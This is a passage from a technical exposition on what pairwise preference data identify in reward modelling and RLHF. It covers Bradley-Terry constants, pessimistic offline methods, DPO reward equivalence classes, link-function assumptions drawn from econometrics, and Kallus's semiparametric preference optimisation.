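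The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward gaps that the assumptions allow. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero and about 0.0066 at a gap of five, so allowing gaps of up to five makes the first part of the bound about 38 times looser than if all gaps were near zero. This happens because, when one response nearly always wins, we learn little from another win about how much better that response is.

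### One unlucky comparison

Small errors on the compared pairs do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with one prompt and four responses, here called A to D. Their proof assumes that people compare A with B $n-1$ times and B with C once. The last column of the table shows the fitted rewards when B wins its comparison with C, for $B = 2$ and a very large $n$.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if B beats C |
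|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third feature is zero for every response, so its weight does not affect any reward. That weight can take whatever value makes the weights sum to zero, so in this example the constraint does not limit which rewards the model can represent.

B is worse than C by 1.0, so it wins their one comparison about 27% of the time. When B wins, that result is the only evidence about the first weight, and the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows. The fitted weight stops at 1.36 only because of the limit on length. A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, then picks A instead of D and loses 1.0. More comparisons of A with B never correct this. The expected loss approaches 0.27 as $n$ grows, which is above the 0.1 stated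 in the theorem.

Yet the estimate converges in the semi-norm. The first weight is wrong by about 2.4, but only one of the $n$ comparisons involves it, so with 500 comparisons it adds only about 0.11 to the measured error. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues found that the error in the semi-norm shrank while the greedy policy stayed bad. The problem is coverage more than identification, since repeated comparisons of B with C would determine the first weight.

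Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic method, which considers every $\theta$ within the error bound, values each policy by the least favourable of them, and picks the policy whose worst case is best. A and B depend on the first weight, which might be very low, so their worst case is bad. D differs from C only by the second weight, which the many comparisons of A with B have measured well, even though D itself was never compared with anything. With enough data the method picks D, and its loss in this example is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. In general the loss is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ if the data cover the best policy well, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They regard the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF as an informal version of this pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses like those in the data.

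### What the reference vector is for

The guarantee about the policy does not need the constraint because it concerns only differences within prompts. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi$ another one, the loss from using $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\theta^{*\top}\big(\phi(x,\pi^*(x)) - \phi(x,\pi(x))\big)\big].$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so any constant $c(x)$ cancels. But the pessimistic method values one policy at a time, and a single policy's value does contain the constants. If they are free to vary, the least favourable $\theta$ is one with very low constants, and every policy looks terrible. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a reference vector $v$ from the features:

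$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta}\; \theta^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))] - v\big),$$

with the minimum over the $\theta$ that remain plausible. For any fixed $\theta$, this lowers all policies' values equally and so changes no ranking. It does change how uncertain the values are, and the bound on the loss reflects this. It is the error bound above multiplied by a coverage coefficient,

$$\Big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v\big)\Big\|_2,$$

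which is large if the vector in the inner brackets points in directions that the comparisons hardly cover.

The theorem allows any $v$, but a bad choice makes it worthless. In the paper's example, one prompt has two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The comparisons don't determine the first weight. With $v = 0$, the coefficient grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, but with $v = (1, 0)$ it is at most one. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

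That rule fails in the two-prompt example. Suppose both prompts are equally common and people compare each pair equally often. The best policy gives A and C, so its average features are (½, 0, ½, 0). With $v=0$, or with the features of any single response as $v$, the coefficient is about $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$. The paper recommends a $\lambda$ proportional to $1/n$, so the theorem's bound on the loss doesn't shrink as people make more comparisons. Averaging $v$ over both prompts solves the problem. With B as the reference for the first prompt and D for the second, $v = (0, ½, 0, ½)$ and the coefficient is about one. The bound therefore shrinks here only if $v$ gives each prompt the same weight as the policy's average does. Indicator features are the hardest case, and the problem may be milder with real features, which many prompts share.

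### Subtracting a reference trajectory

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the linear reward and allow any class of reward functions on whole trajectories. They need no constraint to fix the level. Their method keeps all rewards whose likelihood is close to the maximum and then picks the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}[r(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}[r(\xi)]\Big),$$

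where $\mu$ is a known reference distribution over trajectories. They explain that comparisons measure uncertainty about the difference between two trajectories' rewards but cannot measure it for one trajectory alone. If the class contained $r + c$ for every constant $c$, the worst case without the second term would be minus infinity for every policy.

They recommend taking $\mu$ from the data, as the distribution of one of the two trajectories in each comparison. The learned policy is then at least as good as the behaviour that produced those trajectories, up to an error that shrinks with more data. Their coverage coefficient also uses reward differences. It compares how large a candidate reward's error can be on the difference between the target policy and the reference with its error on the differences between compared trajectories. For linear rewards, their rate matches that of Zhu and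 colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

Zhan and colleagues draw the two trajectories in each comparison independently, so people may have to compare trajectories with different starting points. In a language model, that would mean comparing answers to different prompts, which could link the prompts' constants. If annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt $x$ keeps its own undetermined constant $c(x)$. Subtracting the reference still works, provided that each prompt is as common under $\mu$ as under the policy, because the average of $c(x)$ is then the same in both terms. This is the condition that $v$ had to satisfy above.

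A lower bound in the same paper, presented as a result about coverage, is really about identification. Suppose the data contain each individual step of the best policy often enough, but not necessarily its whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that any method can then have a loss that no number of comparisons can remove. The data must cover whole trajectories, which is much harder. In their construction, data that fall short by a factor of 2 at each step fall short by a factor of $2^H$ for trajectories of $H$ steps, which is about a million for 20 steps.

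Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, study learners that can ask for new comparisons. They note that preferences reveal the reward only "up to a constant", and they turn this into a procedure for producing ordinary reward labels:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the resulting trajectory $\xi_0$ as the reference.
2. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory $\xi$, check whether all remaining candidate rewards roughly agree on $r(\xi) - r(\xi_0)$. If they do, return that difference.
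3. Otherwise ask people to compare $\xi$ with $\xi_0$ many times, convert the winning frequency into a reward gap, and return the gap. Then discard the candidates that disagree too much with the gaps measured so far.

Every label is too low by the same unknown amount $r(\xi_0)$, which lowers the value of every policy equally. The procedure also works with labels for single steps, because all episodes in the paper have the same length, so the shifts add up to the same total for every policy. If some policies could end an episode early, the total would depend on the policy, and the shift could change how policies rank.

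Every comparison involves $\xi_0$, so the comparison graph is a star and therefore connected. Applied literally to a language model, this design would compare every answer to every prompt with one fixed answer to one fixed prompt. Keeping one reference answer for each prompt would be more natural. The labels would then be off by a function of the prompt, which doesn't affect the choice among answers to the same prompt.

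The conversion in step 3 needs a known link function. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link is unknown, the best policy can remain undetermined even when there are only two candidate links. No choice of reference fixes this. They also consider people whose choices fit no utility. In that case, they seek a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, instead of seeking a reward.

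### DPO and classes of equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced direct preference optimisation in 2023, put rewards that differ only by a function $c(x)$ of the prompt into one equivalence class, instead of constraining the constants or subtracting a reference. Such rewards predict the same choices and lead to the same policy under the KL-penalised objective of RLHF.

Fix a prompt $x$ and define

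$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad Z_r(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x).$$

If we put this into the objective for the prompt $x$, the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_r(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

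The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the unique best policy. Replacing $r$ with $r + c(x)$ multiplies both the numerator of $\pi_r$ and $Z_r(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and the factor cancels.

The converse also holds for all responses that the reference model can produce. If two rewards lead to the same policy, the formula for $r(x,y)$ shows that they differ only by $\beta\log Z_r(x) - \beta\log Z_{r'}(x)$, a function of the prompt. Each class therefore corresponds to exactly one policy. This is why DPO can skip the reward model. It puts

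$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy $\pi$ directly. This $\hat r$ is the one member of its class with $Z_{\hat r}(x) = 1$. DPO thus has a normalisation too, with one condition for each prompt, where Zhu and colleagues have one condition in total.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers that the reference model gives equally often, with rewards of 1.10 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives the first answer 75% of the time, so the implied rewards are $\log 1.5 = 0.41$ and $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, which still differ by 1.10. Rewards of 11.10 and 10 give the same policy and implied rewards.

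### Several policies with the same loss

Normalising every prompt does not make DPO's solution unique. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (2025) argues that the DPO loss may have several minimisers, only one of which implies rewards that match the true ones up to a constant. The paper attributes this to a known weakness of the Bradley-Terry model, whose maximum likelihood estimate is not always unique.

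Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, that the reference model gives equally often, and $\beta = 1$. People choose A over B 75% of the time, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so every policy that gives A three times as often as B minimizes it. One such policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 20% and 20%, which is the correct policy if C is exactly as good as B. Another gives them with probabilities 30%, 10% and 60%, and it has the same loss even though most of its answers are C, which nobody has judged.

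The criticism is correct, but it attributes too much of the problem to Bradley-Terry. Thurstone's model would leave C just as undetermined, since no comparison links C to the other two. The problem isn't specific to DPO either, because a separate reward model fitted to the same data could assign any reward to C, and the policy trained on it would change accordingly. In practice, both methods settle C's value by generalising from other prompts and answers.

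The paper proposes an energy-based model whose maximum likelihood estimate is always unique, and a training method derived from it outperformed DPO on open benchmarks. Developers can train it on the same pairwise data, but those choices contain no information about C, so any single value the method gives for C must come from the model's assumptions or from other prompts. Better benchmark scores suggest that the assumptions are useful, but they are weak evidence that the method has recovered what people would think of C.

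### What the fit recovers when the model is false

All the results so far that estimate a reward assume that some reward function generated the choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead. Their basic object is the probability that $y$ is chosen, given that $y$ and $y'$ appear together for the prompt $x$, which is defined whether or not a utility function generated the choices.

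They prove that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and the rejected answers come independently from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

up to the usual constant. Conversely, whenever the model holds, some pair of independent distributions gives the same choice probabilities. Developers sometimes build preference data in just this way, by taking the "good" answer from one generator and the "bad" answer from another. If the good generator writes a certain answer three times as often as the bad one, its reward is $\log 3$. The model then fits perfectly, but the reward measures which generator an answer probably came from, and no person need have preferred anything. On the other hand, when developers produce the good answer by editing the bad one, the two are not independent, and Pukdee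 and colleagues regard this as a sign that the model may be wrong.

When the model is false, fitting it still gives an answer. They show that, apart from terms that do not depend on the reward, the loss is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{true choice probability}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fit therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true probabilities, with "closest" depending on which pairs people compared most.

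The weights can decide which option gets the highest fitted utility. Take the cycle from earlier, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, all three options get the same utility. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% are of each other kind, the fitted utilities are about 0.78 for A, 0 for C and −0.78 for B. A comes first, although people choose C over A 90% of the time. If B and C are the most frequently compared pair instead, B comes first, and if C and A are, C comes first. People's preferences are the same in all three datasets. The differences between the fitted utilities are unique in each case, so checking for undetermined constants would not reveal the problem.

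An experiment on synthetic data confirms that fitting converges to this closest model. Pukdee and colleagues altered choice probabilities that fit a Bradley-Terry model so that no utilities could reproduce them, but kept the closest model the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to that model's rewards in both cases, with typical errors of 0.10 for the original probabilities and 0.07 for the altered ones. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the original case and 6.6 in the altered one. More data would reduce this prediction error towards zero in the original case, but not in the altered one.

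The paper's only remark about the constants is that the reward is unique up to a constant shift, but its formulas also allow a separate constant for each prompt. They measure the error in a reward by how much that error varies between answers to the same prompt, so these constants have no effect. Like the semi-norm of Zhu and colleagues, this measure makes a normalisation unnecessary.

### Where a convention is enough

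Choosing the constants by convention is safe when every choice gives the same result. This is true for picking the best of several answers to a prompt, for comparing the average reward of two policies on the same prompts, and for the KL-penalised policy, as the proof above shows. But if a developer compares one policy's average reward on coding prompts with its average on medical prompts, the result depends on the convention, because it includes the difference between the average constants for the two sets of prompts.

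Some uses of a reward model don't require even the reward gaps. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do and the Bradley-Terry model is not a necessary choice. This is right for picking the best of several answers, but not in general for KL-penalised training. In the two-answer example above, doubling the rewards preserves the ranking but raises the share of the better answer from 75% to 90%.

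The undetermined constants are no longer harmless when the policy influences which prompts it will face. Suppose an assistant can either answer a vague request at once or first ask a question, and each option leads to a different second prompt. If annotators only compare replies to the same conversation history, each second prompt has its own undetermined constant. Setting both constants to zero fits the data as well as setting one to zero and the other to five. But if training maximises the total reward over the conversation, the second setting adds five points to the opening move that leads to the prompt with the larger constant, regardless of how good the later replies are.

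The difficulty disappears if annotators judge each reply by how well the whole conversation would go from there, assuming the best possible continuation. The constant for each state then cancels, and the best policy takes the highest-rated action in every state. Zhan and colleagues analyse comparisons of this kind, as do Zhu and colleagues. The assumption is demanding because annotators would have to foresee both what the user will say next and how an ideal assistant would respond.

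## What the assumed choice noise adds to the data

A reward model estimates the utility gap between two responses from how often people go against the majority choice, using a link function to convert that frequency into a gap. Developers assume the link function instead of learning it from the data, so some of the apparent information about people's preferences may come from that assumption.

### Gaps that only errors reveal

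Suppose an annotator never errs and prefers A to B and B to C. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 3, 2 and −100. If a utility function fits, so does any strictly increasing transformation of it, so noiseless choices contain only ordinal information. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) recounts how economists of the early twentieth century found that demand theory needs only a ranking, and then came to treat preference itself as just a ranking. In 1935 the economist R. G. D. Allen wrote that no act of choice could express the intensity of a preference, which left only introspection and questioning as ways to learn about it.

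Asking about more pairs does not change this. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) study an experimenter who records error-free choices from more and more pairs. If the subject respects some objective order, such as more of every good being better, then under fairly general conditions every ranking that fits the choices gets close to the true one. For utilities, they show convergence only when the fitting functions are chosen carefully.

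In 1860, Gustav Fechner measured differences in sensation by treating just noticeable differences as equal steps, so he could use people's failures to tell two weights apart as a unit of measurement. Thurstone applied the idea to qualities without a physical scale, such as good handwriting. If people choose A over B 90% of the time and C over D 60% of the time, the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D, provided that the same link function applies to both pairs, but how much larger depends on the function's shape.

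The table shows this for four kinds of independent noise. The unit is the utility gap that produces a 75% preference. The last column gives the predicted chance of choosing A over C when people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time.

| Noise in each option | Gap at 60% | Gap at 90% | Gap at 99% | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Thurstone) | 0.38 | 1.90 | 3.4 | 91% |
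| Gumbel (Bradley-Terry) | 0.37 | 2.00 | 4.2 | 90% |
| Exponential | 0.32 | 2.32 | 5.6 | 87.5% |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 0.32 | 3.08 | 31.8 | 85% |

The four links give nearly the same estimated gap for weak preferences, but for a 99% preference the estimate depends mostly on the assumed noise. The assumption can be tested, at least in principle, because the links predict different results for a third comparison, as the last column shows.

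Even when the link is known, the choices don't determine how to interpret differences between the numbers. In the Gumbel row, A, B and C have utilities of 2.20, 1.10 and 0, and strengths of 9, 3 and 1. B is halfway between C and A in utility but only a quarter of the way in strength, and both descriptions fit the choices. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility "relatively cardinal" if fixing the format of the representation leaves only its zero and unit free. Bradley-Terry utilities fit this definition because making probabilities depend on utility differences is a choice of format.

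The choice between utilities and strengths matters when outcomes are uncertain. B for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between A and C if we average utilities, but the coin flip is better if we average strengths, because its average is 5 and B's strength is 3. RLHF maximises the average reward over the responses a policy might give, so it relies on the fitted numbers to rank such gambles. Choices between two definite responses cannot show whether people would rank the gambles the same way.

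### What Yellott proved about Gumbel noise

Pairwise choices cannot show that the noise is Gumbel, but choices from larger sets can narrow down its distribution. For independent noise terms that share one distribution, Yellott proved that if choices from pairs and triples follow Luce's axiom for all utilities, the noise must be Gumbel, with only its mean and variance left free. He conjectured that choices from triples would also determine the shape of any other noise distribution, but later found a counterexample.

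He also derived Gumbel noise from a weaker condition than Luce's axiom. Suppose someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this.

Ordinary reward modelling does not depend on these results, because it uses pairs and assumes only that the difference between the two noise terms is logistic. The results matter when annotators pick the best of several responses. Even then, larger choice sets don't identify the noise distribution if the noise terms may be correlated, because adding the same random amount to every option's utility changes no choice.

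Pairwise choices can also fit a different account of how people choose. In 1969, the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model in which each option has a threshold, lower for preferred options, and the chooser has a fluctuating level of excitation. If the level exceeds one threshold, the chooser takes that option. If it exceeds both, the chooser picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the level keeps fluctuating until it exceeds at least one. Yellott showed that for pairs this model makes the same predictions as the exponential noise in the table. With three options, no model with independent, identically distributed noise can reproduce its predictions.

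### One link of unknown shape

Now suppose we know only that the link $F$ is strictly increasing and the same for every pair. The choice probabilities then put the utility gaps in order:

$$p_{ij} > p_{kl} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u_i - u_j > u_k - u_l.$$

With few options, this gives only inequalities. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the utility gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. If we set $u_C = 0$ and $u_A = 1$ by convention, then $u_B$ is between 0 and ½. The logistic link would give 0.27, but so far the data are equally consistent with any other value in that range.

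Adding more options narrows the range for $u_B$. Suppose people choose A over a fourth option D 60% of the time, as often as they choose B over C. The gap between A and D must then equal the gap between B and C. If people choose D over B 67% of the time, the gap between D and B is larger than the gap between B and C, so $u_B$ is below ⅓. Now suppose people choose D over a fifth option E 60% of the time, and E over B 57% of the time. The gap between D and E also equals the gap between B and C, and the gap between E and B is smaller. The gap between A and B is therefore between two and three times the gap between B and C, and $u_B$ is between ¼ and ⅓. Using a smaller gap as the unit would give a more precise result.

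Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, turned this into a theorem. It has two main conditions:

- If $p_{ab} \ge p_{cd}$, then $p_{ac} \ge p_{bd}$. Utility differences have this property, since $u_a - u_b \ge u_c - u_d$ can be rearranged as $u_a - u_c \ge u_b - u_d$.
- The options leave no holes. If people choose one option over $a$ less often than some frequency $q$ and another more often, there is an option that they choose over $a$ with exactly that frequency.

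Some utility then exists whose differences order all the choice probabilities, and it is unique up to its zero and unit.

The reason for the uniqueness is that gaps add up. Suppose $u$ and $v$ both fit, each with its own link. They order the gaps in the same way, so $v_i - v_j = m(u_i - u_j)$ for some increasing function $m$. For three options with consecutive gaps $s$ and $t$, adding the gaps in $v$ gives

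$$m(s) + m(t) = m(s+t).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If $s$ and $t$ can take every value in an interval around zero, its only increasing solutions are $m(t) = at$ with $a > 0$, so $v = au + b$. With only two options, there is no second utility difference to add to the first, so $m$ need not be linear, and a function such as $m(t) = t^3$ also works.

If the set of options is rich enough and the same link function applies to every pair, unlimited data determine the relative sizes of the utility gaps without assuming a logistic curve. The logistic assumption then only sets the unit. Real datasets have few responses per prompt, so the assumed shape of the curve still determines much of what the inequalities between gaps leave open.

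### Manski and Matzkin

In 1975, Charles Manski introduced the maximum score estimator, which fits a choice model without a known noise distribution. It picks the utility function that ranks the chosen option higher in as many observations as possible. In the version he analysed in 1985, utility is a weighted sum of observed features, and the noise in a comparison has a median of zero whatever the features are. The better option then wins more than half the time, but the size of its majority does not measure how much better it is, because the noise may be larger for some comparisons than for others.

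Majorities can still reveal exact trade-offs if one feature varies continuously. Suppose people prefer answers that are short and that cite a source. If most choose the answer with a citation when it is less than 80 words longer than the other, and most choose the other when the difference is greater, then a citation is worth 80 words. If lengths differ only by multiples of 50 words, we learn only that a citation is worth between 50 and 100 words. This is why Manski's identification result has a support condition. At least one feature with a nonzero weight must vary continuously over an unlimited range, whatever values the others take, and no feature may be a linear combination of the rest. The weights are then identified up to a common positive factor.

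In 1988 Manski compared several assumptions about the noise. Assuming only that the noise averages zero does not help identify the weights. Suppose A is worse than B by 3, and the noise in A's favour is 4 with probability 60% and −6 with probability 40%. The noise averages zero, yet people choose the worse option 60% of the time. If the noise is instead independent of the features, the weights are identified up to a scale factor under suitable support conditions, even when the noise distribution is unknown.

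In 1992, Rosa Matzkin also dropped the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of the features. She kept the noise independent of the features and restricted the utility to a class in which no function is an increasing transformation of another. One such class contains functions that double when all features double and whose value is fixed at one point. The features must vary continuously enough to trace out the function. Paired comparisons already provide part of the restriction on the utility. The utility gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, which rules out every increasing transformation except a change of scale or level.

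### A policy that needs neither the link nor the unit

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, a paper revised in 2026, applies this econometric tradition to RLHF. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average divergence from the reference model is at most a budget $\kappa$. With the KL divergence, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta^* \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda^*(x),$$

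where $\beta^*$ takes whatever value uses up the budget. This is the DPO formula from the previous section, except that the developer no longer chooses $\beta$.

Subtracting the rewards of two responses to one prompt removes $\lambda^*(x)$. Write $t_{\pi^*}$ for the difference between their log ratios. People then choose $y_1$ over $y_0$ with probability

$$F\big(\beta^*\, t_{\pi^*}(x,y_1,y_0)\big) = \Psi\big(t_{\pi^*}(x,y_1,y_0)\big),$$

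where $\Psi$ is another unknown increasing function, which absorbs $\beta^*$. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both responses affect the choice only through the one number $t_{\pi^*}$. The choices have this form whether or not the class of policies searched contains $\pi^*$, but the paper's guarantees about the learned policy require it to.

A fixed budget makes the unit of reward irrelevant. In the earlier example, where two answers have rewards of 1.10 and 0, a budget of about 0.13 gives $\beta^* = 1$ and a 75% share for the better answer. Doubling the rewards also doubles $\beta^*$, so the share stays at 75% instead of rising to 90% as it did with a fixed $\beta$. Adding a function of the prompt to the rewards still has no effect. But the scale must be the same for all prompts, because inflating one prompt's rewards would give that prompt a larger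 part of the budget.

The developer's choice of $\kappa$ thus determines how far the policy moves from the reference model, as the unit did before. A policy trained with a fixed $\beta$ stays close to the reference model if people have only weak preferences, but one trained with a fixed budget $\kappa$ moves just as far whether their preferences are weak or strong.

Kallus proves that the choices identify the policy's log ratios up to exactly the changes that leave the policy the same. The proof uses Cauchy's equation and requires that, for every gap $s$ that a candidate policy implies and every small enough gap $t$, some prompt has three responses with $s$ and $t$ as consecutive gaps, and that people compare all three pairs. Different prompts can supply different gaps, so three possible responses per prompt may be enough. But datasets with a single pair for each prompt contain no triples.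 The condition can still hold for the population from which the pairs come, but in any finite dataset the network has to link the pairs by generalising across prompts.

Kallus proposes three ways to learn the policy. The first finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate policy. The second estimates the link by smoothing the observed choices against the index $t$. Because the smoothed curve need not increase, this method cannot distinguish a policy from one with all its preferences reversed. Kallus therefore fixes the direction afterwards by checking whether the index is positively correlated with the choices. The third takes pairs of comparisons and scores a policy higher when it gives the larger index to the comparison that the first-listed response won.

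In a simulation with ten possible actions, Kallus generated choices from the link

$$\tfrac12\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big) + \tfrac12\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big),$$

where $u$ is the reward gap. At $s = 0$ this is a logistic curve, and a gap of 0.5 gives an 88% preference. At $s = 1.5$ the same gap gives only 51%, although a gap of 2.5 gives 99%. Such a link could arise in practice if annotators favoured whichever response came first and developers shuffled the order.

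Kallus averaged 1,000 runs of 1,000 comparisons each, at a KL budget of 0.2. All methods, including DPO, performed well with the logistic link. DPO and the third method, whose practical version uses a logistic loss, got worse as $s$ grew. The smoothing method did best at every $s$. The first method was less accurate but almost unaffected by the change of link.

The methods ranked differently in an experiment with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 5,000 prompts. The scores of an existing reward model served as the true rewards, and DPO again got worse as the link became less logistic. Of the new methods, the third was now the most stable, and the other two were noisy. Kallus advises reading this experiment qualitatively because each setting had four runs. Both experiments used simulated choices, so they show how a wrong link can affect DPO, but not how far real annotators are from the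 logistic curve.

### When some pairs are noisier than others

All of this depends on one link for every pair. Suppose instead that each pair has its own noise scale $s_{ij}$:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{s_{ij}}\right).$$

A utility gap of 0.22 with a noise scale of 0.1 gives a 90% preference, while a gap of 4.05 with a noise scale of 10 gives 60%. The first pair could be two copies of an answer, one with a spelling mistake, and the second could be two long legal opinions that reach different conclusions. A Bradley-Terry fit with the noise scale fixed at one would estimate the first gap to be 5.4 times as large as the second, although it is 18 times smaller.

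If the noise scale $s_{ij}$ can vary freely across pairs, the data identify only a ranking. Any utilities that put the majority's choice first in every pair reproduce the data exactly with $s_{ij} = (u_i - u_j)/\log(p_{ij}/p_{ji})$, as long as no probability is exactly 50%. Kallus points out that when only the median of the noise is known, all reward models that get the sign of every gap right fit equally well but can lead to different policies. Linear utilities avoid this problem under Manski's support condition, but flexible neural networks generally do not.

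Choices can show that a common link is wrong. Under any common link, if most people choose A over B and B over C, then the majority for A over C must be at least as large as each of the other two majorities. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would predict 88% for the last pair. One explanation is that a chocolate bar is harder to compare with a fruit snack than with another chocolate.

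Differences in taste could produce the same percentages without any noise, for instance if 39% of people always put Fruit Snacks first. In the two experiments that Si reanalysed, mixed tastes explained such failures better than varying difficulty did. However, majorities of 90%, 90% and 60% can come from one person who finds the last comparison hard, but not from any mixture of people whose choices depend only on utility gaps.

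Utilities can still be identified when noise varies by pair, provided the noise scale is a known function. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much weight a user gives to each of several known reward scores. In each comparison, they divide the score differences by the largest one, which assumes that the noise grows in proportion to that difference. Since the weights sum to one, the overall noise level can be estimated too. The result depends on how accurate the assumed proportion is, because it implies that doubling every score difference between two responses would leave the predicted choice unchanged.

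### Rating responses against fixed thresholds

A less restrictive approach gives each response its own noise. In the Gaussian reward model, the utility of response $y$ is normally distributed with mean $r(x,y)$ and standard deviation $s(x,y)$, and

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2 + s(x,y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show, we can add a constant to all the means, or multiply all means and standard deviations by one positive factor, without changing any choice probability.

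The ambiguity is larger than those two constants when people compare only responses to the same prompt. Each prompt can then have its own constant and factor, which removes the common scale that Kallus needs. Three responses to a prompt also give only three probabilities for six unknowns, and fixing the constant and the factor still leaves four unknowns.

The paper's remedy is to collect two extra labels for individual responses, which record whether a response's utility exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of exceeding them, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

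$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it exceeded the lower threshold 69% of the time instead, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. The thresholds also put all prompts on one scale if judges apply the same standard to every prompt, such as a request for a limerick and a question about tax law.

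In their experiments, Fang and colleagues derive these labels by setting thresholds at two quantiles of the scores from an external reward model or from language models acting as judges. The method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets in which annotators often disagree. But if the external reward model learned only from comparisons within prompts, its scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and the labels depend on those constants. The identification theorem assumes that labels are drawn from the same noisy utility as the choices, and labels can improve performance without meeting that assumption.

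### Response times and strength rankings

Response times may contain the missing information. *Time Will Tell* (2021), by Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer, assumes that people decide faster when the momentary utility difference, including noise, is larger. The noise can vary by pair, but the rule that turns differences into times must be the same for all pairs.

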